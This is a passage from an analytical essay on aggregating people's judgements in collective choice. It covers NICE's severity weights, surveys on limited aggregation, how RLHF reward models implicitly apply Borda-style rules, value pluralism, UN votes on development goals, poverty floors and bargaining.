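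These weights give priority to the worse off in steps, and they still let small benefits add up. In the mild ailment example, 1,700 cures, rather than 1,000, would now equal one young person's life. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a Norwegian proposal under which the number would be 3,000.

In 2022 NICE's weights replaced a 2009 rule that favoured treatments extending the lives of people close to death. The new weights cover more kinds of severe illness. NICE did not derive them from a theory of fairness, but set them so that the average weight per decision would stay about the same, and it reported in a 2024 board paper that it has. Yet according to the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, British studies had typically found no public support for the extra weight the old rule gave.

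How quality of life is measured also affects how cost-effective a treatment appears. In August 2026 NICE adopted new values for states of health, based on a more recent survey of the British public. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* tests the new values on 39 past decisions. Cancer drugs became more cost-effective, while non-cancer drugs that improved patients' lives without lengthening them became less so. The results changed only because the new values weigh living longer against living better differently.

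The Netherlands departs further from simply adding up benefits. Under the rules that Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe, an illness that costs a patient less than 0.1 QALY a year has no claim on public money that could save lives. Above that threshold, the Dutch authority accepts costs of up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per QALY, depending on severity. This is a form of limited aggregation, and such thresholds tend to treat similar burdens very differently. Without discounting, someone who lives from 20 to 80 with a burden of exactly 0.1 loses 6 QALYs, worth up to €120,000 under these rules. Someone who would die at 20 loses 60 QALYs, worth up to €4.8 million. Sparing 40 people the 0.1 burden can therefore justify as much spending as preventing one such death, but sparing a million people a burden of 0.09 cannot.

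### What people say when researchers ask them

If most people reject adding up benefits without limit, the Dutch rule may be closer to public opinion than the English one. Researchers usually test public opinion on this with person trade-offs, asking respondents how many people a health service would have to cure of one condition to match curing a fixed number of people of another.

In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 American students how many people would have to be cured of a lesser condition to equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. Seventeen said that no number of cured hand cysts would be enough. Only two said the same about curing a benign tumour that caused frequent, often debilitating headaches. This pattern fits limited aggregation, but the sample was small. The students were also asked which benefit was larger, not whom to treat, and people may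 answer those two questions differently.

In 2007 Laura Damschroder and colleagues asked 827 people, chosen to resemble the American population, whom they would cure. Given a choice between ten people with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) and up to a million with one paralysed foot, 40 percent would always cure the ten. Only 7 percent would do so when the larger group had paraplegia (paralysis of the legs). Of those who always chose the ten, 59 percent said no number of people in the world would change their minds. If that share was the same in both comparisons, about a fifth of the sample fits limited aggregation. The true proportion may be higher, because a paralysed foot is a serious disability, and some people who think enough paralysed feet could outweigh ten cases of quadriplegia might not think the same of cysts.

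Luptakova and Voorhoeve designed their own survey to avoid these problems. They excluded people who did not rate a fatal disorder as worse than paraplegia, and paraplegia as worse than a mild nail disease, which left a main sample of 389 British adults. Participants advised a health director who could fund only one of two equally expensive programmes. They first chose between curing 100 people of the fatal disorder and curing 100 people of a lesser condition. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder then said how many cures of the lesser condition would make the programmes equally good, or said that no number would.

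In the comparison with the nail disease, 71 percent answered that no number would be enough, while 13 percent gave that answer in the comparison with paraplegia. The results below combine each person's two answers.

| What the two answers fit | Share of participants |
|---|---:|
| Full aggregation | 12% |
| Limited aggregation | 33% |
| Always saving lives first | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

Most people in the table's last row gave curing 100 people of paraplegia the same priority as saving 100 lives, although they had rated the fatal disorder as clearly worse. They may have been refusing to make a painful choice. Luptakova and Voorhoeve also suggest that many may agree with Taurek that a rescuer may sometimes spare one stranger a smaller loss instead of saving another's life. The table uses the more lenient of two classifications, which does not count equal priority against a theory when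 the person had rated the two conditions as close in severity. Under the stricter one, the share of people who fit limited aggregation falls to 25 percent and the share who fit full aggregation falls to 10 percent.

*Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* found somewhat different preferences among the Chinese public. People preferred to spread small health benefits over many patients, but to concentrate benefits on fewer patients once each gain exceeded about 4.6 years. So a gain of ten years can be worth more than twice a gain of five. This pattern doesn't require limited aggregation, because enough small gains could still outweigh a large one.

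### How much wording matters

Damschroder's team found that the share of people who refused to rank a severe condition above a milder one depended heavily on the question. Twelve percent refused when reminded that the group they passed over would go untreated, compared with 43 percent when asked which group would benefit more. People who imagined making the decision themselves also refused less often (21 percent) than people who only evaluated it (32 percent).

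Luptakova and Voorhoeve also told some participants that the health system already covered the fatal disorder, and others that it covered only the milder conditions. The first message seemed to make people more likely to answer that no number of lesser cures would be enough, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for participants' characteristics. The second had no significant effect. So the British answers changed fairly little with this information, which is some evidence that they were more than a reaction to the wording.

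Information can also change people's views. In a British public dialogue about NICE's methods, very few participants realised at first that recommending a new drug takes money from other care. Once they understood this, many took a more nuanced view of giving extra weight to severe illness. Their later answers seem a better guide to what they value, because people who are unaware of the loss to other patients have not weighed it against the gain.

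### What public opinion can settle

These surveys are good evidence against the claim that only philosophers resist adding up small benefits. They also matter for legitimacy, since NICE spends public money in the public's name. But *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* points out that such surveys usually don't examine the reasons behind people's values. For example, two people may refuse to trade a life for any number of nail cures, one because she respects the dying patient's claim and the other because he can't feel the difference between a million and a billion.

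The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that people may feel hardly any difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. If people refuse to add up benefits because of this numbness, their refusal is poor evidence about morality, since the eighty-eighth person has as much to lose as the first. But numbness doesn't fully explain the refusal. Research suggests that people's untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so some number of nail cures should still feel more important than a life.

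Even a clear and well-informed majority could be wrong. If most people wanted the NHS to give less weight to the health of an ethnic minority, NICE should refuse, and it would need an argument from fairness to explain why. People who give limited answers to two questions also have not seen what else their view commits them to. A researcher could show them the cycle of deaths, lost hands and broken legs and ask which judgement they would give up. Some might accept that small harms add up, while others might keep all three judgements and give up the idea of a single ranking.

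Luptakova and Voorhoeve argue that their results cast doubt on the legitimacy of the usual rules. That seems fair, since only about one participant in eight gave answers that fit full aggregation. But every alternative also fits the answers poorly. Two thirds of the sample gave at least one answer that conflicts with limited aggregation, so NICE would face the same objection if it adopted that rule.

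## What happens when an algorithm learns one objective from many people?

Some computer scientists collect many people's judgements about particular choices and use an algorithm to fit an objective to those judgements. A health service that adds up QALYs, by contrast, chooses its objective first and learns later what the public thinks of it.

An early example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to groups that can use it, so someone has to weigh a recipient's need against the length of the drive. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the nonprofit's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Each participant built a computer model of their own views on who should receive food. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation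 for the staff.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and thought it fair. When the researchers tested it on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making the service less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. But the way the researchers asked people to build a model may have influenced the beliefs it recorded.

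### Four sets of judgements

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses existing data, including the food data, which contain 45 choices from each of 19 participants. The other data are judgements about kidney patients, chatbot answers and trolley problems (choices about which group of people or animals should die). The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a food recipient's size and distance, and estimated the weights from that person's choices. They then calculated how well different rules would satisfy everyone, compared with choosing at random. Their benchmark is the rule that maximises the sum of utilities, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem.

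One rule the researchers tested is random dictatorship. For each decision, the system picks a participant at random and does what that person would do. Nobody can gain by lying, because a participant's answer matters only when the system picks them, and then a truthful answer gets them the best result. But a mild preference counts as much as an intense one. The table shows how much of the best possible total this rule loses, and how often the estimated utilities correctly predicted choices the researchers had held back.

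| Judgements about | Features | Choices predicted correctly | Utility lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kidney patients | 5 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food recipients | 7 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The trolley figure is the least reliable, since a coin toss would predict half of those choices correctly. The losses are smaller where majorities are larger. In principle the loss has no limit, and it is worst when a large majority with a weak preference opposes a small group with a very strong one. The researchers did not find that pattern in these data, but it fits the dispute between Jones and the football viewers.

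Adding up the estimated utilities also requires a common scale. In the researchers' model, the more consistently someone chooses one option over another, the larger the gap in utility between them. The gap is 1 for a person who picks the same option 73 percent of the time and about 3 for a person who picks it 95 percent of the time. Unless designers rescale the numbers, careful people will count for more than careless ones. If they do rescale, they need a reason to prefer one scale to another, as defenders of the zero–one rule did.

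The same paper shows how to maximise the sum while guaranteeing everyone some minimum. The result is another weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Among the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers, maximising the sum alone left some worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented this but lowered the average, and most of the reduction came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences.

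Another guarantee lets a person's loss be larger when society gains more. A designer picks a number γ between 0 and 1, called the degree of public spirit, and allows a change only if, for every person who loses,

(1 − γ) × that person's loss ≤ γ × the average gain.

The rule permits replacing the Partial plan with the Full plan only if γ is at least 0.9, because Cal loses 6 and average welfare rises by 2/3. If maiming Cal fed a million pairs like Ann and Ben, the average gain would be almost 4, and a γ of about 0.6 would be enough. The required γ would never fall below 0.6, even if still more people were fed, because the rule uses the average gain and not the total. A designer who chose 0.5 would therefore protect Cal however many people stood to gain, whereas under Scheffler's multiple he lost protection once enough people did.

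But these floors protect the people whose judgements went into the system, who may not be the people it affects. The "utility" in the kidney data belongs to respondents who said which patient should get a kidney. A floor keeps the result from going too far against any respondent's opinion, but it doesn't directly protect the patient who goes without. Cal would get this protection only if he were one of the respondents.

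### How a reward model combines judgements

Most makers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use people's judgements in a less visible way. Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer y a score r(y), so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

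probability of preferring y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that 73 percent will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the engineers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

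The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single correct score. If annotators disagree because they value different things, fitting the scores applies some rule to settle their disagreement. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers often adopt such rules without examining them ethically.

Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out this theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* for the case where engineers know what share of people prefers each answer in every pair, and the model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, no tiny change to a single score can improve the predictions, which implies that each answer's average predicted win rate across all its comparisons equals its actual average. Predicted win rates rise with the score,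 so answers with higher actual win rates get higher scores. This is the Borda ranking, because an answer's Borda score is its average win rate on a different scale.

Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. An answer's Borda score here is the share of people who prefer it to one of the other two answers, plus the share who prefer it to the other.

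| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **1.4** | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C, yet B gets the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that 58 percent of people will prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. Training can then magnify the small gap between the two answers' scores. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, gentle training might make B 1.4 times as likely as A, and training ten times as strong would make it about 21 times as likely.

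B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 percent of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. But many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This changes the objective, though it looks like tidying the data. The ranking then depends on how many majority contests each answer wins, so A comes first.

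### Copies and unanimous judgements

C affects the result even though everyone prefers B to it. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The Borda count violates independence in the same way, as we saw, but in an election someone has to nominate the extra candidate. Here a language model generates the candidates, and it often generates the same answer in many wordings.

Suppose it produces three paraphrases of A. The first group ranks all four versions of A at the top, the second ranks them at the bottom, and people are evenly split between any two versions. Each version then scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7, while B scores 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6. A now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind.

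Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are. The four versions of A would share roughly the weight that A had alone, and B would come first again. Someone still has to define which answers count as similar, since two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close in wording but opposite in meaning.

A reward model can also rank one answer above another when everyone prefers the second. The Borda count never does this, but the theorem assumed that each answer could have any score. A real reward model has to score unseen answers using features they share with other answers. Suppose a model scores answers by a weighted sum of brevity and accuracy, with a limit on the overall size of the weights, and its only annotator cares ten times as much about accuracy as about brevity.

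| | Brevity | Accuracy | Value to the annotator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short answer | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Careful answer | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Plain answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short answer wins two of the three comparisons, and in both it is much shorter than its rival. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on brevity. But the careful answer is slightly longer than the plain one, so the model ranks it lower, even though the only person it learned from preferred it. This example is adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), which explains that disagreements among several annotators can limit the weights in much the same way, even if engineers set no limit.

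Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum will respect unanimous judgements if the compared answers differ equally in every direction and by equal amounts. Engineers might therefore reduce the problem by choosing which answers annotators compare. Even with such data, the model can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking when one exists.

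These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Thousands of annotators also rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a developer writes down a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treats each as a voter. One answer could then be better than another on every principle and still receive a lower score.

### What comparisons leave out

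A comparison shows which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. If people sometimes choose at random between options they find nearly equal, the proportion choosing each answer gives some information about how strong their preferences are. That information isn't enough to tell which answer produces more welfare, as these two populations show. Their choices follow the formula above, with each person's own welfare in place of the reward.

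| | Effect of A compared with B | How often they choose A | Average effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First population | Everyone gains 0.4 | 60% | +0.4 |
| Second population | 80% gain 1.1, 20% lose 10 | 60% | −1.1 |

The annotators choose A in 60 percent of comparisons in both populations, so the reward model gets the same data. But A is better on average in the first population and much worse in the second, where a fifth of the people suffer a severe loss. Those people almost never choose A, but the others choose it often enough to keep the overall rate at 60 percent.

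Halpern and colleagues compare the welfare produced by the best answer with the welfare produced by the answer the reward model favours, when each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1. Let η measure how reliably people choose whatever is better for them. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows, for large η, at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to its square. More reliable choices make the worst case worse because a person who always picks the better option, however slight the advantage, doesn't reveal how large the advantage is.

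With only one comparison from each person, an algorithm can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Asking the same people the same question twice can help, because indifferent people will often contradict themselves and people with strong preferences rarely will. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. A designer could then maximise total utility, give priority to the worse off, or use any other social welfare function. How long annotators take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

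### Choosing without a score

Scores force the answers into a ranking, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Some methods, such as maximal lotteries, don't use scores. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it. If we draw one answer from it and one from any other lottery, people on average prefer the maximal lottery's answer at least half the time. For the three blocs that disagreed about hunger, disease and climate, the maximal lottery gives each goal a one-third chance. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so it picks A in the example with A, B and C.

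Nash learning from human feedback extends this idea to a whole language model. Engineers train the model against versions of itself, rather than to maximise a score, to find the way of answering that does best against its strongest rival. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, this method loses welfare by a factor of only about η/2 in the worst case, and that no method can do better with one anonymous comparison per person. Near-copies can still change the lottery, although exact copies can't.

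This seems to be an improvement when the cycle is the problem. But it does not help Cal if the others care only about their own lives, because a maximal lottery would then always choose the Full plan, the majority winner. The welfare guarantee limits how badly the method can do on average, and one person's ruin may hardly affect the average.

### Three decisions that come first

All these methods start from a set of people and a way of questioning them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views has to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Each decision can have major consequences, and Baum warns that some of the options are catastrophic.

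The food project made all three choices. It gave standing to donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, but not to the people who eat the food. It measured views by having participants build models, which may have shaped the result, and combined them with the Borda count. In the example with A, B and C, changing who has standing can be enough to change the winner. If the first group made up 70 percent of the annotators instead of 60, A would win with a Borda score of 1.4 to B's 1.3. A company could cause this by hiring more annotators in one country than in another.

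Baum denies that designers can "let the AI figure it out". A machine that asked people whose views should count would first need a way to choose whom to ask, and it would need a rule for combining their replies. A designer who gave up on social choice and built in a moral theory would still have to decide, for example, whether to count future generations or the machine itself.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. A person's choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations, and the choice looks the same either way. Scrolling data can't show whether a website's users want to keep scrolling. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices, but to decide which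 ones are distorted they need a standard that doesn't come from preferences.

Preference rankings also leave out people's reasons. One group may rank free speech above moderation because it cares about finding the truth, while another ranks it below because it cares about human dignity, but the rankings record only the order. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent what people value and why, so that the systems can apply those values in new situations and people can argue about them. The researchers accept that such models are still mostly theoretical.

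This criticism is right about the input. A system that knew people's reasons could distinguish a destitute man who wants to eat from a rich man who wants another Bugatti. But it would still have to aggregate people's views, because even after a full exchange of reasons, some people will want a scarce food donation to go to the poorest organisation and others will want it to go to the one that has waited longest. The food has to go somewhere, and any consistent way of deciding where will favour some views over others.

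Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar reply about chatbots. In their model, ordinary RLHF satisfies each person exactly as well, on average, as a random dictatorship in which each annotator's chance of being picked equals their share of the labels. This holds if annotators answer consistently and each labels the same share of every kind of question. Developers who say they have chosen no weights have therefore set them through their hiring of annotators. The researchers concede that explicit weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

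Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving different people different answers. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn a separate reward model for each group, or adapt to each user, at the risk of reinforcing what people already think. This works for a question about writing style, because one user's answer need not affect another's. But personalized answers can't settle who receives a donated kidney, because only one patient can have it.

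## What can guide collective choice without a complete common objective?

The Sustainable Development Goals are the nearest thing to an agreed list of human aims. All 193 member states of the United Nations adopted the 17 goals in 2015 and promised to reach them by 2030. The second goal is to end hunger, and its first target is safe, nutritious and sufficient food for everyone all year round. Other goals cover poverty, schooling, clean water and the climate. Governments called the goals indivisible and gave them no relative weights, so a finance minister who can fund either school meals or village wells cannot use the list to work out how many meals a well is worth.

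Anyone who adds up progress on the goals has to decide how much each one counts. According to a summary of the UN's 2026 progress report on the news site allAfrica, 36 percent of the 139 targets with trend data were on track or making moderate progress, 49 percent were advancing too slowly, and 15 percent had slipped below their 2015 levels. Each target counts once in these percentages, however many people it affects. Equal counting is harmless in a progress report, but a government that spent its budget to raise the 36 percent figure would be treating every target as equally important.

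### How far governments still agree

In March 2025 an American delegate told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the goals and will no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course, ESG Dive reported. According to Global News, he objected that they advance a soft form of global governance.

Most governments still vote for texts about food, but governments now agree without a vote much less often. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, the Assembly passed a resolution on agriculture, food security and nutrition on 15 December 2025 by 180 votes to 1, with the United States against and Israel and Paraguay abstaining. All 41 economic resolutions that day went to a recorded vote, and the European Union's representative regretted that states had called votes on almost all the social and human rights resolutions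 that used to pass by consensus. At the July 2026 forum that reviews the Sustainable Development Goals, ministers needed two votes to pass a declaration that had until recently been routine, according to *SDGs* (2026) from CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. They deleted a reference to a climate agreement by 82 votes to 54.

A right to food would go further than a goal, because a hungry person could claim it against a government. A government can want less hunger and still oppose such a right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises the right, but the United States signed the covenant without ratifying it. The United States joined the consensus on a right to food resolution in 2011, but in 2021 it and Israel voted against a similar text, which a UN General Assembly committee approved by 180 to 2. The American delegate said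 that the right lacks a definition in international law, and that the text's idea of food sovereignty could justify protectionism that makes hunger worse, according to the United Nations' *Third Committee Approves 11 Drafts Covering Use of Mercenaries*.

Governments can also support the right but fail to deliver it. *Cuba Advocates for UN Resolution on Child Nutrition* (Vasquez, 2026), published on a site hostile to the Cuban government, describes Cuba championing a text on children's access to nutritious food during a severe food crisis of its own. These votes are also a count of governments rather than people. Of the 36 states that reported on their progress at the 2026 forum, CIVICUS rates 17 as seriously restricting their citizens' freedom to organise and dissent.

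### Goods without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin, a British philosopher and historian of ideas, argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people have many genuine ends, that these can conflict, and that no single scale measures them all. Governments may have left out exchange rates only because they could not agree on them, but on Berlin's view, called value pluralism, some values have no exchange rate. Berlin did not mean that values are matters of taste. He thought a society may be right to give up some liberty for more equality, but that it loses something the extra equality doesn't replace.

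Pluralism alone doesn't prevent a complete ranking, since a shopper who cares about both taste and price may still be able to rank every loaf in the bakery. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described the stronger claim that some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

His test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a district can have a school or a clinic, and neither seems better. Adding one nurse improves the clinic, so if the two had been equally good, the clinic would now be better than the school. If neither seems better even then, they weren't equal to begin with.

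The test can't distinguish between the school and the clinic having no ranking and their merely being hard to rank. Someone who doesn't know which of two sealed envelopes holds more money will still be unsure after a friend adds a penny to one, even though one does hold more. It helps to ask what information is missing. If doctors can't tell which of two malaria drugs saves more lives, they could find out with a larger trial. But officials might know what would happen to every pupil and patient and still find no reason to rank the school above or below the clinic. Further research would then only delay the choice and leave the district with neither building in the meantime. Philosophers such as John Broome think many of these cases are vague, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

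Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be comparable. A school that barely teaches anyone to read is clearly worse than the clinic. Suppose that school improves in tiny steps until it is the one the district was considering. Chang thinks no tiny step could turn two comparable options into two that nobody can compare. She concludes that the school and the clinic are comparable, and because neither is better and they aren't equal, she calls them "on a par". Her argument is open to the same doubt as Norcross's steps from a death to a headache, because many small steps can cross a vague boundary. But whether or not parity exists, the example of the bad school shows that two goods may have no general exchange rate and still be easy to rank when one option offers a great deal of one good and the other hardly anything. Preventing a famine, for example, is better than repainting a museum,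 even if nobody can say how much art is worth a life.

Gaps in a ranking are risky when choices come in a series. An official who has approved the clinic with the extra nurse could switch to the school, since it isn't worse, and then to the clinic without the nurse, since that isn't worse than the school. She would end up with the same clinic and one nurse fewer. She can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has turned down, but then she has to keep track of her earlier choices.

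### Acting where every reasonable weighting agrees

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagines three children who each want the same flute. Only the first can play it, the second has no other toys, and the third made it. He thinks impartial people could defend any of the three claims. But he thinks people who disagree about the flute can still agree that a famine is unjust, so they don't need a complete theory before they act.

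The same idea can guide a choice between development projects. Suppose reasonable people agree that freeing one person from hunger matters one to three times as much as giving one person clean water, but disagree about the exact figure.

| Project | Freed from hunger | Given clean water | Score if hunger counts once | Score if hunger counts three times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Farms | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |
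| Wells | 20,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| Canal | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |

The farms beat the canal at every weight in the range, although they bring clean water to fewer people. The wells beat it too, so nobody has a good reason to build the canal. The choice between the farms and the wells depends on the weight and changes at 2.5. If officials may replace a project only when every weight in the range favours the change, whichever of these two they built first will stay, and the people it already serves will benefit from the disagreement about the weight.

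Whoever decides which weightings are reasonable also has a lot of power. When the weight on Cal's units ranged from one to two, both plans beat No plan. If the range included eight, the Partial plan would no longer beat No plan at every weight, and Cal could avoid even the tax. Someone who accepts a constraint against maiming will also refuse to rank the Full plan above No plan, whatever the weights. If that view counts as reasonable, only the tax has general support, and Nozick's followers would object even to that. Each additional view makes agreement rarer, and without agreement Ann and Ben stay hungry.

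### A floor under everyone

Another approach is to set a floor that nobody should have to live below, and count the people who do. This requires judging whether each person is above or below the floor, but not weighing one person's gain against another's loss. With a floor of 3, one person is below it under the Full plan (Cal), two under No plan (Ann and Ben), and nobody under the Partial plan, so the Partial plan is best by this count. Other floors give different answers.

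| Floor | Below it, Full plan | Below it, Partial plan | Below it, No plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A floor of 7 favours maiming Cal, though it sounds more generous than a floor of 3. Even with a floor of 3, the count ranks the Full plan above No plan, so it would permit the injury if the tax were unavailable. The count measures only how many people are below the floor, not how they got there.

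The choice of line matters just as much outside the example. The UN's count of 645 million hungry people in 2025 uses a low line. According to SDG Knowledge Hub's *Hunger, Food Insecurity Down, But Regional Progress Uneven*, 25.8 percent of the world's people were moderately or severely food insecure that year, and 32.7 percent, about 2.7 billion people, could not afford a healthy diet. A right to food would also require deciding how much food a person may claim.

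The count also ignores how far below the floor people are. It would be the same if the injury left Cal with minus 50 instead of 2. Sen criticised this in his 1976 work on measuring poverty. A government that wants a lower count does best by helping people just under the floor, and it could even take food from someone at 1 to lift someone else from 2.9 to 3. The total can also fall while the number of people in much deeper trouble grows. Chronic hunger fell in 2025, but the UN's expert on the right to food, Sofía Monsalve Suárez, told a meeting in October 2026 that 1.4 million people face catastrophic conditions, nine times as many as in 2016 (reported by allAfrica).

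The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures in 1984 that can take depth into account. In simplified form, each person with welfare w below a floor f adds

(f − w)ᵃ

to the total. If a is 0, this is the plain count. If a is 1, it adds up the shortfalls, and if a is 2, it squares them first. With a floor of 3, two people at 2 are worse than one person at 0 by the plain count (2 to 1), but the order reverses if we add up shortfalls (2 to 3), and the gap widens if we square them (2 to 9). The improvement comes at a price. We now need a unit for comparing one person's shortfall with another's, which the plain count did without.

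Risk creates a different problem if the floor has absolute priority over everything above it. Suppose everyone is above the floor, and a lorry could deliver a cheap medicine that would give a million people ten more healthy years each. The trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a pedestrian so badly that she falls below the floor. No benefit above the floor can make up for that chance, so the trip is forbidden. We could ignore risks that small, but a million such trips would probably injure somebody. Or we could decide that keeping one person above the floor is worth, say, 10,000 units of welfare above it. The trip is then allowed, because the expected loss is only 0.01 units, but the floor has become part of a weighted sum and no longer has absolute priority.

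Once everyone reaches the floor, the plain count cannot rank one outcome above another. It is the same whether everyone has 3 or half have 3 and half have 9. Rich people who have helped to pay for the floor can then keep everything else, so the default favours them.

### Bargaining from what people have now

People who share no ranking may still agree to a change that each of them prefers to the present situation. If Ann, Ben and Cal start from No plan, the Full plan leaves Cal 7 units worse off and the Partial plan leaves him 1 unit worse off. He can veto both and has no reason to accept either unless the other two offer him something in return.

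Suppose the tax is the only change available, and Ann and Ben can compensate Cal by working for him. The tax gives Ann and Ben 7 units in total and takes 1 from Cal. If we pretend that welfare can be transferred like money, that leaves 6 units to share. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal. Here everyone gains 2 units, so Ann ends with 3, Ben with 4 and Cal with 11. Cal, who was already the best off, gains as much as each of the two people who were hungry.

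Like the earlier rule that multiplied people's welfare, Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. But it can give a desperate person less because she is desperate. Suppose Ann and Cal must agree on how to divide 90 loaves, or neither gets any. Cal's utility is the number of loaves he gets, and Ann's is the square root of hers, because her first few matter so much that she dreads leaving with nothing. If Ann gets x loaves, the product of their utilities is √x × (90 − x). Nash's rule picks the division that makes this product largest, which gives Ann 30 loaves and Cal 60. Rawls objected that dividing things according to people's power to threaten one another is not justice, and it is hard to see this division as fair.

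The starting point matters even more than the formula. If the tax were already in force, Cal could not remove it without Ann's and Ben's consent. If the Full plan were in force, they could veto any proposal to stop maiming people in Cal's position. Moving from any of the three plans to another makes somebody worse off, so without compensation the existing plan always stays in place. Bargaining can't show which starting points are fair, though it can improve on one that is.

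Consensus at the United Nations works in much the same way, since one government can prevent it. Governments were due to approve a declaration on preparing for pandemics by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The Assembly passed it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports. Voting let the Assembly act despite the objections, but it could not make the objectors share the declaration's aim, and General Assembly resolutions mostly do not bind states. Governments can still reach consensus on some matters. In November, after weeks of negotiation, all member states agreed to hold a water conference every three years, according to WAM's *UN General Assembly adopts, by consensus, landmark UAE-tabled resolution* (2026). WAM is the state news agency of one of the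 two countries that proposed the resolution. Governments can probably agree more easily on a timetable for meetings than on who will pay for wells.

### Letting a fair procedure decide

A vote can settle a choice when bargaining ends in deadlock. If everyone's body is off limits, the Full plan is not on the ballot, and Ann and Ben outvote Cal two to one for the Partial plan over No plan. The vote requires no common ranking or comparison of welfare, and Cal can accept the result as legitimate while thinking No plan would be better.

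The outcome depends mostly on the list of protected rights. Without it, the majority picks the Full plan. If the list protects Cal's income as strictly as his body, the tax can't be put to a vote either, and No plan wins by default. Voters can't settle this just by voting on the list, because they would first need to know what a majority may include in it. A fair procedure therefore can't replace arguments about rights. Cal may also lose every vote for the rest of his life if Ann and Ben always agree, and having an equal vote would then do little for him.

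Lotteries give a permanent minority a better chance of getting its way. They work well when people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as a single ration, but badly when one of the options is an outrage. If the three drew lots among all their plans, Cal would have a one-in-three chance of being maimed. Under random dictatorship his risk would be two in three, because when Ann and Ben care only about their own lives, both put the Full plan first. The Partial plan would have no chance, since it is nobody's favourite.

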